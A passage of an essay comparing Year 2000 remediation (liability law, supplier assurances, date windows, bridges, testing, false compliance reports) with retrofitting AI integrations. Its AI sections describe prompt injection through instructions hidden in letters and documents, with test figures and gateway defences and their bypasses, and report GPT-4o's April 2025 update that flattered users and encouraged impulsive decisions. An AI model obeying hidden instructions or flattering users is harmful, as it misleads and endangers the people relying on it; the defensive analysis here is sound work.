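- **Shared fault:** outside contract cases, a company generally paid only for its own share of the blame. If it was 20% responsible for a $1 million loss, it owed $200,000, with exceptions for fraud and for some losses that another defendant could not pay.
- **Punitive damages:** for businesses with fewer than 50 full-time employees and for individuals worth no more than $500,000, the limit was $250,000 or three times the compensation, whichever was lower. It did not apply if the defendant had meant to cause harm.
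- **Contract terms:** courts had to enforce written disclaimers strictly, unless they conflicted with certain state laws.
- **Avoidable losses:** a customer could not recover losses that it could reasonably have avoided using information it had or should have had.

The last rule gave customers a reason to read what suppliers published. A customer that ignored a free repair posted on a software company's website might lose its compensation. But the rule on contract terms favoured suppliers whose standard contracts already excluded liability. The law did not cover claims for personal injury or wrongful death, so the maker of a life-support machine still had the strongest reason to get the dates right.

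### Whether disclosure improved and how many people sued

The President's Council credited the 1998 law with increasing disclosure about products and repairs. Large telephone companies said they would share information with smaller ones. Electricity industry leaders held regional conferences where local companies discussed faults and tests, particularly for embedded chips. The head of the Information Technology Association of America, a trade group, said the law helped businesses work together.

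These accounts came from people who had wanted disclosure to improve. Four months after the law passed, the Senate committee was still complaining that companies were reluctant to report poor compliance and that many industry survey results remained secret. Manufacturers' response to the FDA improved greatly, but by then the deadline was closer and the FDA had narrowed its mailing list, sent reminders and published the names of some companies that had not answered. The law probably helped, but the records don't show how much.

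The number of lawsuits is easier to establish. In mid-1999, FindLaw's *Litigation Already Underway* reported that Gartner had counted 790 letters by March demanding compensation or repairs, up from 11 in early 1998. GAO's *Federal and State Court Cases That Invoked the Y2K Act* (2000) identified only 95 cases that raised Year 2000 issues, despite forecasts of $1 trillion in legal liability. Plaintiffs filed 53 of the cases before the Y2K Act could apply, and parties invoked the Act in only 18 of the other 42.

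The count was probably incomplete because most courts did not track such cases. It also could not include disputes that companies settled after a notice. Most plaintiffs in the 18 cases wanted the seller to pay for an upgrade or replacement. SCL's *Battling over the Bug* describes similar results in earlier cases. One customer received $250,000 from a software supplier and $10,000 from the retailer, and two class actions ended with free upgrades.

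Senator Patrick Leahy told IT World Canada that big companies had mostly used the 1999 law "to delay or sidetrack relief to consumers", and defendants had indeed been the first to invoke it in 15 of the 18 cases. Harris Miller of the trade association said it had prevented a "legal firestorm". GAO found only one case from 2000, filed in March, although its search ran into the summer. The simplest explanation is that few systems failed badly enough to sue over, in which case the old rules might not have led to a wave of lawsuits either.

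### How bank regulators handled suppliers

American bank regulators required banks to do more than collect written assurances from suppliers. In guidance issued in March and April 1998, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, through which the regulators coordinate their rules, told banks to list their critical suppliers, monitor their progress and set dates for switching to a contingency plan if a supplier fell behind. Banks also had to test critical products and services, even those a supplier had certified.

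Thousands of small banks used the same data-processing companies, so testing separately would have duplicated work, as the hospitals' letters had, at much greater cost. The regulators therefore accepted proxy testing, in which a processor ran tests with a representative group of banks and shared the results with the others. A bank could rely on the results if it used the same service on the same platform. The regulators also examined many of the processors directly.

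The condition about the platform matters just as much for AI. If ten insurers use the same version of a letter-sorting product with the same settings, one insurer's test can help the other nine, but not an eleventh that has connected the product to its payment system.

### What AI deployers receive

A provider's main public account of a model is often a system card, which describes the model, its tests and its known weaknesses. System cards for leading models can run to hundreds of pages and include unflattering results, so they are much more informative than the letters Anderson received. But the provider tests the model under conditions it chooses, and an insurer may use the model with different instructions, data and permissions.

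Agents are less well documented. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), examined 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with their developers. The researchers found no published internal safety test results for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four had a system card for the agent itself. Some developers may have run tests without publishing them, but deployers cannot base decisions on results they have not seen.

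Contracts rarely provide reliable assurances either. Standard terms for hosted models commonly disclaim any warranty that the output will be accurate and leave the customer to check it. A large bank may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small firm normally has to accept the standard ones. Suppliers have much the same incentive to be vague as they did in 1998, because a precise statement about an AI product is easier to hold against them.

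The US government tried a standard declaration for software in general. From 2022, OMB required agencies to have software producers attest that they followed certain secure development practices, such as protecting the computers on which they built their products. The chief executive or a delegate had to sign the standard form, which carried a warning that deliberately false statements could be a crime. The form was therefore harder to evade than a letter of comfort, but it covered how a company developed software, not how an AI feature would behave. In January 2026, OMB withdrew the requirement and let each agency choose its own checks, which can still include the form. Agencies can now ask more relevant questions, but suppliers may again have to answer a different set from each customer.

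The United States has had a more specific rule for health-records software since January 2025. Developers that want federal certification for certain software have had to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply. For a tool that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, a hospital should be able to see the tool's purpose, its inputs, the uses its developer warns against, how well it performed and how often the developer updates it. The developer can mark some items as unavailable, such as performance on outside data, which is also useful to know.

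In December 2025, the health department proposed repealing this requirement as part of a wider cut to its certification rules. Developers could still provide the information voluntarily, but hospitals would have to ask for it, much as British hospitals had to write to equipment makers in 1998.

### From provider to vendor to deployer

An assurance about an AI product usually combines facts from several companies. In the case of the meeting-summary tool described earlier, the provider knows how it tested the model. The vendor knows what instructions it gives the model, which files the tool can search and whether it keeps the recordings. The employer knows that its lawyers discuss confidential cases in meetings. None of them alone can say whether the tool is safe for the lawyers to use.

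Information can disappear at each step. The provider may report that its model followed malicious instructions hidden in a document in 2% of tests. The vendor may turn this into "our tool uses a rigorously tested model", and the employer's technology department may record it as "vendor confirmed safe". The 2% figure was the most useful part, because the employer could have used it to decide whether to let the tool open attachments.

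The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build those models into AI systems, with an exemption for some open-source models. It also requires providers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions that describe the system's performance and limits. An employer that uses an ordinary summary tool has no similar right to the model provider's documentation, so it has to get the relevant facts from the vendor.

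The small number of leading providers could make the work easier. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents they studied depended on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. If a thousand vendors each ask the same provider about the same model, they repeat the hospitals' mistake. A clearing house could hold one set of answers for each model version, and each vendor would only have to add its own changes. The clearing house could publish the answers as unverified at first and then check a sample, starting with the products that could do the most harm.

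### Rewriting a vague assurance

Suppose a vendor sells the letter-sorting product that an insurer uses for its claims. The insurer asks whether the product is safe, and the vendor replies:

> Our AI is built on industry-leading technology and undergoes rigorous testing. We are committed to the highest standards of safety and accuracy.

The insurer cannot do anything with this. A useful reply might read as follows, with all names and results invented:

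> This statement covers LetterSort 4.2, using the provider's model version of 14 September 2026 and revision 31 of our standard instructions, for typed letters in English. The product can read and file letters but cannot send messages or make payments. From 1 to 10 October 2026, our staff ran it on 5,000 letters that experienced claims handlers had already sorted, and on another 200 in which we had hidden instructions to misfile the letter. It filed 4,860 of the 5,000 letters correctly (97.2%), misfiled 12 of the 400 letters about injuries (3%), and obeyed 3 of the 200 hidden instructions. We have not tested handwritten letters, and no outside organisation has checked the tests. This statement expires on 31 March 2027, or as soon as the model, our instructions or the product's permissions change. We will give 30 days' notice of a planned change and repeat the tests before releasing it. If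 we have to make an urgent change, we will tell you within 24 hours. Your contact is the head of product testing, who can supply the full results.

The insurer receives about 300 injury letters a day, so a 3% error rate means about nine will go to the wrong place. The test included only 400 injury letters, so the true rate could plausibly be from under 2% to about 5%, or roughly 5 to 16 letters a day. If that is too many, the insurer could add a tick box for injuries, have a clerk search the other categories for words such as "hospital", or reject the product.

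The insurer should also try the product on a few hundred letters from its own customers, who may write differently from those in the vendor's test. If many of the insurer's customers write by hand, the vendor's results do not apply to their letters.

The vendor can keep its promise of notice only if its provider warns it early enough, so it could ask the provider for a fixed model version and an agreed notice period before that version is withdrawn. The insurer should put the notice period and the duty to repeat the tests in its contract with the vendor, because a letter may not be enforceable. It should also record the letter's expiry date in its inventory, with the name of the employee who will request the next one.

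## Repairing, wrapping, replacing or retiring systems

A Year 2000 team that learned from a supplier's letter that a product was faulty still had to decide what to do about it. GAO gave agencies the choice of converting, replacing or retiring a system. A team could also wrap a system, which meant correcting dates as they entered and left it without changing its code. The choices for an AI integration are similar, although the vendor or the provider makes some of them.

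### Expanding years to four digits

The most thorough repair was expansion, which meant storing 1999 instead of 99 in every file and changing every program that used them. Thomas considers it the best solution because it left no ambiguous dates. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA, 1998), which regulates American credit unions, called it a "true fix" but warned that it took the most time and resources.

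Most of the work was in the connected programs. *Strategies for Solving the Y2K Problem* (Gothard and Rodner, 1998) describes a 100-character billing record that contained two dates. Expanding both dates lengthened the record to 104 characters, and every other program that read it had to handle the extra four. Suppose a record begins with a date and a name, such as 991231SMITH. After expansion it begins 19991231SMITH, and an unrepaired program that reads the name from the seventh character would get "31SMITH".

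Gothard and Rodner worked for a company that sold Year 2000 tools. By May 1998, they were advising organisations with large applications to start an expansion only if nothing else would work, because too little time was left to trace all the connections.

The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem listed ten approaches. One used the fact that the calendar repeats every 28 years. For example, 1972 and 2000 were both leap years that began on a Saturday. A program could subtract 28 from each year, do its calculations as if 2000 were 1972, and then add 28 back.

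### Windowing: guessing the century from a cut-off

Windowing kept the two digits and added a rule for working out the century. With a cut-off of 20, the program added 2000 to any stored year below 20 and 1900 to any other:

| Stored year | Year the program uses |
|---|---|
| 00 | 2000 |
| 19 | 2019 |
| 20 | 1920 |
| 65 | 1965 |
| 99 | 1999 |

A program with this rule prints the correct date on 31 December 2019 and a date in 1920 the next day. As with the original error, programs that handle future dates fail sooner. If a five-year permit issued in 2016 expires in 2021, the program reads the expiry year as 1921 and treats the permit as invalid from the day it is issued.

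A higher cut-off would have lasted longer, but two digits can represent only 100 years. If a pension office had chosen 40 in 1999, its program would have read current dates correctly until the end of 2039, but it would have read a birth year of 1930 as 2030. Gothard and Rodner suggested picking out such records by account number and giving them a different cut-off. That works, but it adds another special case to the code that later programmers have to discover.

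Some teams used a sliding window, in which the cut-off moved forward by a year every year. This always leaves room for future years, but the system starts to misread older ones. In NCUA's example, the cut-off is 35 in 1998 and would reach 51 by 2014. The system would then read a 1950 birth year as 2050, in the year the customer turned 64.

Two repaired programs could also interpret the same date differently. If one used NCUA's sliding window and the other a fixed cut-off of 40, then in January 1999 the first would read a loan due in "37" as due in 1937 and the second as due in 2037. Even the regulator's own table of examples mistakenly converts the stored year 42 to 2043.

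Two programs with the same cut-off could still assign the same two-digit year to different centuries. With a cut-off of 50, the Senate committee's version of the rule puts the year 50 in the 1900s, while the version in an article in The Conversation puts it in the 2000s. NCUA told credit unions to record how they had repaired each program, including its cut-off and whether the window was fixed or sliding. They would have needed to record the whole rule, including which century the cut-off year itself belonged to.

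Windowing was nevertheless a reasonable choice for a team that was short of time, because it was cheaper than expansion, easier to test, and left the files unchanged. Gothard and Rodner acknowledged that with a cut-off of 30, the owner had to retire the program by 2029 or move the cut-off before then. They advised storing the cut-off in one named place so that a later programmer could easily find and change it.

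### Bridges, replacement and retirement

Repaired and unrepaired systems had to exchange data for months or years, so teams wrote bridges, small programs that converted dates from one format to another. If a repaired pension system needed the year as 2005 and a payroll product still sent 05, a bridge could add the 20. NCUA noted that temporary bridges also let a credit union start testing its repaired systems before the rest were ready. GAO also asked for filters to deal with incoming data that did not meet the new standard.

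Removing a bridge was harder than building one. When the maker of the payroll product switched to four-digit years, the bridge had to be removed at the same moment, or it would add a second "20" and turn 2005 into 202005. Gothard and Rodner called this "extremely risky" because the timing depended on another company.

Replacing a system avoided repairing its old code, but one replacement could require others. CFO's *Testing the Code* (1999) quotes the director of North Carolina's Year 2000 office as explaining that a new version of a program might need a new version of Windows, which might need more memory, and then somebody had to install it all on 20,000 workstations. About 2% of the state's roughly 100,000 PCs were beyond repair, and replacing them at an estimated $1,800 each would cost around $3.6 million.

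According to Thomas, most companies that replaced software could not resist adding features. Their projects ran late, and when the deadline came, the new software went into service with too little testing. He describes an Australian utility that could no longer issue accurate bills or collect direct debits after such a replacement. It ran out of money, and the state government had to rescue it.

Retirement was the cheapest choice when nobody needed the system. Toronto abandoned its bus schedule information system instead of repairing it. GAO advised agencies not to switch off an old system until its replacement had passed its final tests.

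### The failures of January 2020

Twenty years later, several systems failed within days of each other, and journalists suspected windows with a cut-off of 20. The Register's *Y2K quick-fix crick?* (2020) reported two of the failures below and the one in New York. Hackaday's *Parking Meters Throughout the Years and Year Related Bugs* (2020) covers the New York failure in more detail. Splunk's customer notice, *Timestamp recognition of dates with two-digit years fails beginning January 1, 2020*, describes the fourth.

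| System | What happened | Explanation given | Was it a Year 2000 window? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters from Britain's vehicle licensing agency | A letter carried a date in 1920 | A "blip" in printing | Probably: the date was exactly 100 years out |
| New York parking meters | About 14,000 stopped accepting cards | An anti-fraud setting | Possibly |
| Trimble's electronic logs for lorry drivers | Some devices restarted continuously | Satellite and server clocks disagreed | No clear sign |
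| Splunk's software for searching activity logs | Unpatched copies could misdate new records | The software recognised two-digit years only up to 19 | No, but the limit was similar |

None of the organisations confirmed that an old repair had expired. Mott (2020), in *Y2K20?*, relays a *New York Times* report that the meters' operator had failed to update the anti-fraud setting. Ducklin, in *Is the Y2K bug alive after all?*, doubts the window theory because the city dated the failure to 2 January, and a window should have failed on the 1st. But a failure on the 1st could have gone unnoticed, since New York does not charge at meters on New Year's Day and few drivers would have tried to pay. Even so, an expired setting would explain the failure as well as an expired window would.

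Splunk was founded in 2003, so its fault cannot have been left over from a Year 2000 repair. Its programmers had made a new assumption about how long their code would last. Splunk found the limit in time to warn customers and published two corrections, but each set a new deadline. The old pattern for recognising dates accepted two-digit years beginning with 9, 0 or 1. The new one also accepts those beginning with 2, so it works only until the end of 2029. The second correction, for dates stored as a count of seconds since 1970, moved a limit from September 2020 to November 2023.

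Forgetting a deadline creates a lot of work when the faulty equipment is scattered. New York had to send staff to update all 14,000 meters by hand. Unpatched copies of Splunk's software could not correct the dates of records they had already taken in, so customers had to load the data again. Many organisations use such software to find out what their systems did and when, so a fault like this could spoil the activity logs that an AI retrofit depends on.

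### How often repairs introduced new errors

Changing old code was risky even when the change was simple. Thomas once addressed 60 IT directors from a large British group, and none was confident they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors. Programmers had kept their own undocumented versions of the software and then left.

Estimates of the error rate appear in CFO's article, ESJ's *Countdown to Year 2000* (1999), AgileConnection's *The Y2K Bust* and *Ten Myths About Y2K Inspections*. Two of the estimates come from Capers Jones, who chaired the consultancy Software Productivity Research.

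| Who gave the figure | What it counts | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Angelo, of the inspection company Reasoning | Errors even the best programmer makes while changing code | 3 per 100 changes | ESJ |
| Jones | Defects in repaired COBOL programs | At least 1 per 144 lines | ESJ |
| Jones | New defects still present after testing | 7 per 100 fixes | AgileConnection |
| Gartner | Errors left after repair, old and new (forecast) | 10–100 per 100,000 lines | CFO |
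| Pratt & Whitney, a maker of jet engines | Repaired programs that needed another change | 3% | CFO |
| Unnamed estimates | First fixes of any kind that are wrong | 70% | *Ten Myths About Y2K Inspections* |

These figures are hard to reconcile. One defect per 144 lines is about 700 per 100,000, seven times Gartner's upper figure. Angelo's company sold code inspections, so he had an interest in a high number. Only Pratt & Whitney reported a count from its own programs. The count came from a pilot with 400 programs, and all the errors were minor.

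Jones's 7% would also imply far more faulty programs than Pratt & Whitney found. If each program had ten fixes, and each fix had a 7% chance of leaving a defect, about half of the repaired programs would contain at least one. Part of the gap may exist because they counted different things. Pratt & Whitney's tool checked for date errors, so it could miss a repair that handled the date correctly but broke a discount calculation. The true share of faulty programs could be anywhere from a few per cent to most of them.

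Repair teams also missed dates. A tool could find a COBOL field called WS-DATE by its name, but a program might copy that field into WS-HOLD1 and then into WS-HOLD2, whose names give no sign that they hold dates. Other faults involved no two-digit field. *The Y2K Bug In BSD 2.11 That Survived 2000* (Posch, 2026) describes one in an old operating system, where a programmer had hard-coded the twentieth century. In September 1999, ESJ's *Stalking the Y2K Phantom Menace* (1999) reported that missed dates and bad fixes had led to a second wave of repairs.

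Some repairs did more damage than a wrong date on a printout would have. According to Thomas, a faulty Year 2000 fix caused the military satellite failure that sent the Defense Department to its backup procedures. Processing stopped for two and a half hours, and the attempt to correct the fix left very little data coming through for several days. A last-minute repair to another system delayed flights along the East Coast. These failures strengthen the case for leaving harmless faults alone, as Anderson would have done with most of those at Cambridge.

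Controls on AI systems can cause the same trouble. Suppose an AI agent that processes invoices has not opened a folder for three weeks, so an administrator removes its access. If the agent needs the folder only for the month-end accounts, nobody will notice the mistake until then.

### The matching choices for AI

The letter-sorting product described earlier obeyed 3 of 200 instructions hidden in test letters. An insurer that found this unacceptable could try five remedies.

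The provider could train a new version of the model to ignore more of these instructions. The insurer would not have to install anything, but it could not make the provider train the new version, which might sort ordinary letters differently.

A second possibility is a gateway, a program that sits between the model and other software, much like a bridge or filter. It could work as follows if the insurer had its own claims program:

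1. The claims program sends each letter to the gateway instead of directly to the model.
2. The gateway checks that the program is allowed to use the model and blanks out any bank details.
3. It records the remaining text and forwards it.
4. When the model replies, the gateway checks that the reply is one of the insurer's 12 categories and sends anything else to a clerk.
5. It records the category and passes it to the claims program.

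A gateway gives the insurer a log and a place to stop all the traffic, without changing the model. But it cannot check whether a permitted category is the right one, so a hidden instruction to file an injury letter under "complaints" would succeed. Programs with their own credentials for the model can also bypass the gateway unless the insurer cancels those credentials. If the gateway breaks down, everything that depends on it stops working too.

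Narrower permissions limit the harm a system can do, though they don't improve the model. This product can only read and file letters, so if the model obeys an instruction in a letter, the result is a delay. If the product could also approve payments, obeying the same instruction could cost money, and removing that permission would probably be the most valuable repair available.

The insurer could also replace the model, or remove it and go back to using clerks. A replacement has its own faults, and the insurer, like companies in the 1990s, may be tempted to add features at the same time. Going back to clerks requires trained staff, whom the insurer should have kept as part of a contingency plan.

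| Remedy | Year 2000 counterpart | Who can carry it out | What it may not reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the model | A supplier's corrected version | The provider | Copies on other people's computers and devices |
| Gateway | Bridge or filter | The deployer for its own programs, the vendor for its product | Traffic from personal accounts or directly from a vendor to a provider |
| Narrower permissions | No close counterpart | The deployer, if the product has the right settings; otherwise the vendor | Harm the AI can do within its remaining permissions |
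| Replacement | Replacement | The deployer for its own programs, the vendor for a model inside its product | Other integrations that use the old model |
| Removal | Retirement | The deployer, if it can switch the feature off or stop using the product | Staff who carry on with personal accounts |

Gateway rules in an AI retrofit can become long-lived workarounds, like the date windows used in Y2K repairs. Suppose the insurer adds a rule that holds back letters with hidden text because the current model sometimes obeys it. Two years later, the model has changed twice, the employee who wrote the rule has left, and nobody knows whether the rule is still needed. Anyone can calculate when a date window will stop working, but the gateway rule has no built-in end. The insurer would have to choose a review date and record it with the reason for the rule, the model version, the owner and a test for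 whether the fault remains.

### Central changes and the copies they miss

OpenAI's experience in April 2025 shows how quickly a provider can repair a hosted model. On 25 April, it released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, excessively flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. None of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users had to install anything.

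The fault had reached those users just as easily. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including new training signals from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Its standard evaluations and user trials looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

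Restoring the old version also removed the improvements OpenAI had wanted to make. A company whose staff drafted customer letters in ChatGPT would have had its model changed and changed back within five days, without asking for either change. If it had checked the quality of the letters on 26 April, its results would have been out of date by the end of the month.

A provider cannot itself correct every copy of an openly released model. Anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and run a copy on their own computers. The provider can publish a corrected version, but each owner of a copy has to install it. Similarly, in 2019, customers who used Splunk's hosted service received the correction automatically and could not defer it, while those who ran the software themselves had to apply it to every copy.

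A deployer with its own copy can still use the other four remedies, with the advantage that its model never changes without warning. Correction is harder when the person holding the copy doesn't want it. A fraudster who has downloaded a model can keep the old version indefinitely, and no deployer's gateway or permissions will affect that copy.

### Whether AI removes the labour shortage

Programmers were so scarce in the 1990s that retired COBOL specialists returned to work for high salaries. Forecasters expected repairs to cost more than $4 a line by 1998, but automated tools cut the cost to pennies. Thomas believes this rescued many organisations that had started late.

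Others who worked on the problem were less impressed. Jones (2000), in *How the Internet Reduced Y2K Damages*, wrote that much of the work of such large updates "remains manual and labor-intensive". AgileConnection's account helps explain the disagreement. Several of the tools worked and greatly reduced the effort of one part of the job, but people still had to check the results laboriously, and retesting often took three to five times as much effort as the changes themselves.

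AI has since taken over far more of the programming. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to another programming language. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the move took 11 days with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. According to Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

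GitHub's AI bill was about $120,000, or at most 15 cents a line, excluding salaries. That is close to Thomas's figure of a few pennies a line for the late 1990s, but GitHub's bill covered a complete rewrite rather than only date corrections. A shortage of people to write the changes is no longer a good reason for an organisation that has its source code to put off a retrofit.

In these two projects, the engineers still had the old program and could compare its behaviour with that of the new one. Many retrofits will lack this advantage. A team adding an approval step to a refund agent has no earlier version to copy, so someone has to decide which refunds need a person's consent. A deployer also cannot rewrite a vendor's product, however cheap programming becomes.

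Once AI makes faults easy to find, repairs can pile up, as has happened with security flaws. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a count by VulnCheck, a security firm that was critical of the project. The ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

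The percentage may understate the progress, because some reports were probably recent and a maintainer can fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger. But even a correct report creates work. The maintainer has to confirm the flaw, make sure the fix doesn't break anything, and release it. Then every user has to install it. AI can help with each step, but many maintainers are volunteers who still want to understand a change before they accept it.

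A deployer could run into the same problem with its own AI integrations. If it finds 150 of them, a coding agent might write gateway rules for them all in a week. The owners would still have to work out which rules would interrupt their work, and some integrations will have no owner.

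## Testing the changes and checking the reports independently

If a coding agent writes 150 gateway rules in a week, somebody has to test them all. Year 2000 teams found that testing a change took longer than making it. In its 1997 guide, GAO expected agencies to need over a year for validation and to spend more than half their Year 2000 resources on it. GAO later told Congress that testing was taking 50 to 70% of a project's time and resources.

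Testing was difficult mainly because the programs had so many connections. A programmer could repair one program at a time, but a tester also had to run it with the operating system, databases and other programs it relied on, many of which had also changed. If every program exchanges data with every other, 10 programs have 45 connections and 50 have 1,225. Real programs connect to only some of the others, but the number of combinations to test still tends to grow faster than the number of programs.

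Testers had to check whether a repaired system still processed dates wrongly, whether the repairs had introduced new errors, and whether the system was fast enough for a normal day's work. Few agencies could switch off a payments system for a week for testing, so some needed a copy on separate computers.

### From one program to the whole system

GAO's guide described a sequence of four tests that IBM had developed. The table applies them to an imaginary pension system.

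| Test | What the testers run | Pension example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One program | The age calculation receives a birth year of 1965 and a date in 2000, and must return 35 |
| Integration | Related programs together | The eligibility program receives the 35 and must refuse a retirement pension |
| System | Every part of one system | The testers follow a claim from the first form to the file of payments for the bank |
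| Acceptance | The whole system with real operational data | The testers use a copy of last month's records, including any with missing or mistyped dates |

Each test can find faults that the previous one would miss. For example, the age calculation might return the right number in a format that the eligibility program cannot read, which a unit test would miss.

The testers could reproduce the century change by setting a clock forward. A test might go as follows:

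1. Copy the programs and the database to an isolated computer.
2. Run a day's transactions with the current date and save the results.
3. Set the clock to ten minutes before midnight on 31 December 1999 and let midnight pass.
4. Run the same transactions again, with their dates moved forward.
5. Compare the two sets of results and explain every difference.
6. Repeat the test for 29 February 2000, and for some dates in the past to check that old records still work.

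The isolation mattered because a live system would treat the false date as real. It might bill customers for the wrong month, delete records that appeared to have expired, or fail to run because a software licence seemed to have run out. GAO therefore advised agencies to use duplicate databases even for acceptance tests.

Some parts of the US Defense Department tested less carefully. The DoD Inspector General's *Summary of DoD Year 2000 Audit and Inspection Reports II* (1999) covers 43 audits and similar reviews, 15 of which found shortcomings in testing. Six of those 15 found that nobody had prepared a test plan.

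### Tests that crossed organisations

A system could pass all four tests and still fail when it exchanged data with another organisation. GAO's *Defense Computers* (1999) describes end-to-end testing as checking that a set of connected systems, including outside ones, can carry out a core function together. In its example, a soldier's request for ammunition from a forward depot may pass through systems for supply, transport, reordering and procurement. Testers who checked only the soldier's screen might see a correct date and miss a purchasing system that treated the order as a century old.

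Congress required the Defense Department to include Year 2000 tests in at least 25 military exercises. Each mission-critical system that the department expected to use in a major war had to be tested in at least two exercises, although the department could substitute end-to-end tests if an exercise was impractical or too risky. The command responsible for warning of an air or missile attack on North America identified 65 systems it needed for that task and planned an exercise around them.

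By the end, according to GAO, the Defense Department had reported three kinds of large test:

- **56 large-scale integration tests**, which checked whether connected systems exchanged data correctly.
- **31 major end-to-end tests**, which followed a process such as supply or medical care from start to finish.
- **36 operational evaluations**, in which military commands rehearsed their missions with the date moved forward.

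These tests involved thousands of people and systems around the world. The totals are hard to compare with the original plans. In *The Year 2000 Technology Challenge at the Department of Defense*, Robert Lieberman (1999), the department's assistant inspector general for auditing, told Congress in March that the department was planning more than 76 end-to-end tests. The final total of 31 includes only "major" tests, so the department may have merged smaller tests or left them out of the count rather than cancelled them.

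The totals also measure effort rather than results. Lieberman expected every type of test to uncover numerous faults, and he said people might question how rigorous the tests were if they did not. He called finding unrepaired code "a victory, not a defeat", a new idea for commanders used to aiming for perfect scores. In June 1999, GAO found that the department had not yet decided how to measure the confidence it could place in a test result.

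### Errors that remained after testing

In its 1997 guide, GAO estimated that formal testing generally finds 80 to 90% of software errors and that users discover the rest. If a repaired system contained 1,000 errors, testing would leave between 100 and 200. Most might be harmless, such as a wrong date on a printout, but the testers could not know that about errors they had not found.

GAO's estimate is only a rule of thumb, but it helps reconcile two of the error rates given earlier. If Jones's 7 defects per 100 fixes were those left after testing had found 80 to 90% of the total, there would have been 35 to 70 per 100 fixes before testing. The top of that range matches the 70% estimate for first fixes.

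Systems could fail even on a well-known test date. On 29 February 2000, Louisiana's system for checking whether patients qualified for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, did not recognise the date. GAO reports that the system was out of service for about ten hours.

The software engineer David Parnas thought many organisations had declared success too early. Several of his objections in *Ten Myths About Y2K Inspections*, written for Communications of the ACM's *Inside Risks* column, concern systems that inspectors had ruled out without testing. An inspector might skip a device because it had no clock, even though it could receive dates from another system. Software that didn't need dates might still process them because its programmers had reused code from another product.

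Parnas also criticised searching code for words that suggested dates. He wrote that the people who compiled the word lists seemed to assume that programmers spoke only English and never misspelled anything. A search for "date" would miss a field that a German programmer had named "Datum" or an English programmer had mistyped as "daet".

Parnas's other objections concern the tests themselves. Testing systems one at a time would not reveal incompatible date windows. Lists of critical dates could be incomplete, because a programmer who had overlooked a situation while writing the code might also forget to test it. Parnas quoted the software engineer Harlan Mills: "Planned testing is a source of anecdotes, not data." Mills preferred to choose test cases at random from the kinds of input users would supply, so that the results could be used to estimate how often the software would fail.

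Parnas did not count how often these mistakes occurred, so we cannot tell from his column how many faulty systems went undetected. Organisations that ran end-to-end tests also addressed his objection to testing systems separately. Lists of critical dates worked better for testing clocks than for testing the dates in records, because a birthday or the start of a contract could fall on any day.

### Systems that agencies wrongly reported as compliant

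A test is useful to managers only if they hear the true result. In November 1997, the Defense Department reported that 430 of its mission-critical systems were compliant. Its inspector general examined a sample and estimated that only 109 of the 430, about 25%, had received the department's certification, according to Nextgov's *GAO* (1998).

The audit did not establish that the other 321 systems were noncompliant, although some press reports said they were. Many may have worked well. The department had no proper evidence either way, but it had told the White House that it did.

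Nextgov's *DOD reports more systems need Y2K fix* (1998) gives several reasons for the false reports. Some managers had certified systems without testing or inspecting them, and some had relied on other organisations' statements. Lieberman said officials had not understood that "compliant" meant the system had been tested. William Curtis, who managed the department's Year 2000 work, blamed pressure from the top. He said managers were afraid to report that they would miss the department's December 1998 target because "we 'shot' the messengers".

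The Defense Department's own rules had made it easier to report systems as ready without testing them. Route Fifty's *IG* (1999) describes an audit of the Defense Special Weapons Agency, which looked after the nuclear stockpile. The agency had tested three of its 13 systems but classified all 13 as ready. Its acting director pointed out that the first version of the department's plan had not required tests, and that managers could certify their own systems with a checklist.

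Civilian agencies made similar mistakes. GAO told Congress in August 1998 that OMB based its view of federal progress mostly on agency reports that nobody had consistently checked. GAO had recommended in April that agencies involve inspectors general or other independent organisations in checking. Checking by people who did not do the work is called independent verification and validation. A year later, GAO described several of the results.

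| What the agency had reported | What a check found |
|---|---|
| 15 Agriculture Department systems were compliant | They were replacements that the department was still developing or planning |
| 54 outside systems that Medicare relied on were compliant | None was ready |
| Four Indian Health Service systems were compliant | Their exchanges of data with other systems were not |
| One Commerce Department system was compliant | The checkers had doubts about packaged software inside it and wanted more test data |

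The Medicare result was the most alarming because contractors used those systems to process claims. But GAO chose these cases as examples, so they don't show how common false reports were. Other independent checks were reassuring. For instance, all 13 mission-critical systems in the Defense Department's health programme passed. The inspector general's estimate is better evidence about frequency because it came from a sample, although it covered only one department at an early stage.

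An official at the General Services Administration told GAO that 70% of data exchanges between federal and state governments were compliant, but would not provide supporting documents or let GAO see the database, so GAO could not verify the figure.

The Defense Department responded to its audit by requiring two certifications for each system. Curtis said the report had "caused such a stink" that the department had to act. The department's figures did not become reliable immediately. Government Executive's *Auditors say DoD needs to look at the big Y2K picture* (1999) reports that the department claimed 81% compliance for its mission-critical systems in December 1998 and 72% two months later. The 81% was probably wrong from the start, because repairs had not been undone and the quarterly figures Lieberman gave Congress rose from 52% in November to 72% in February.

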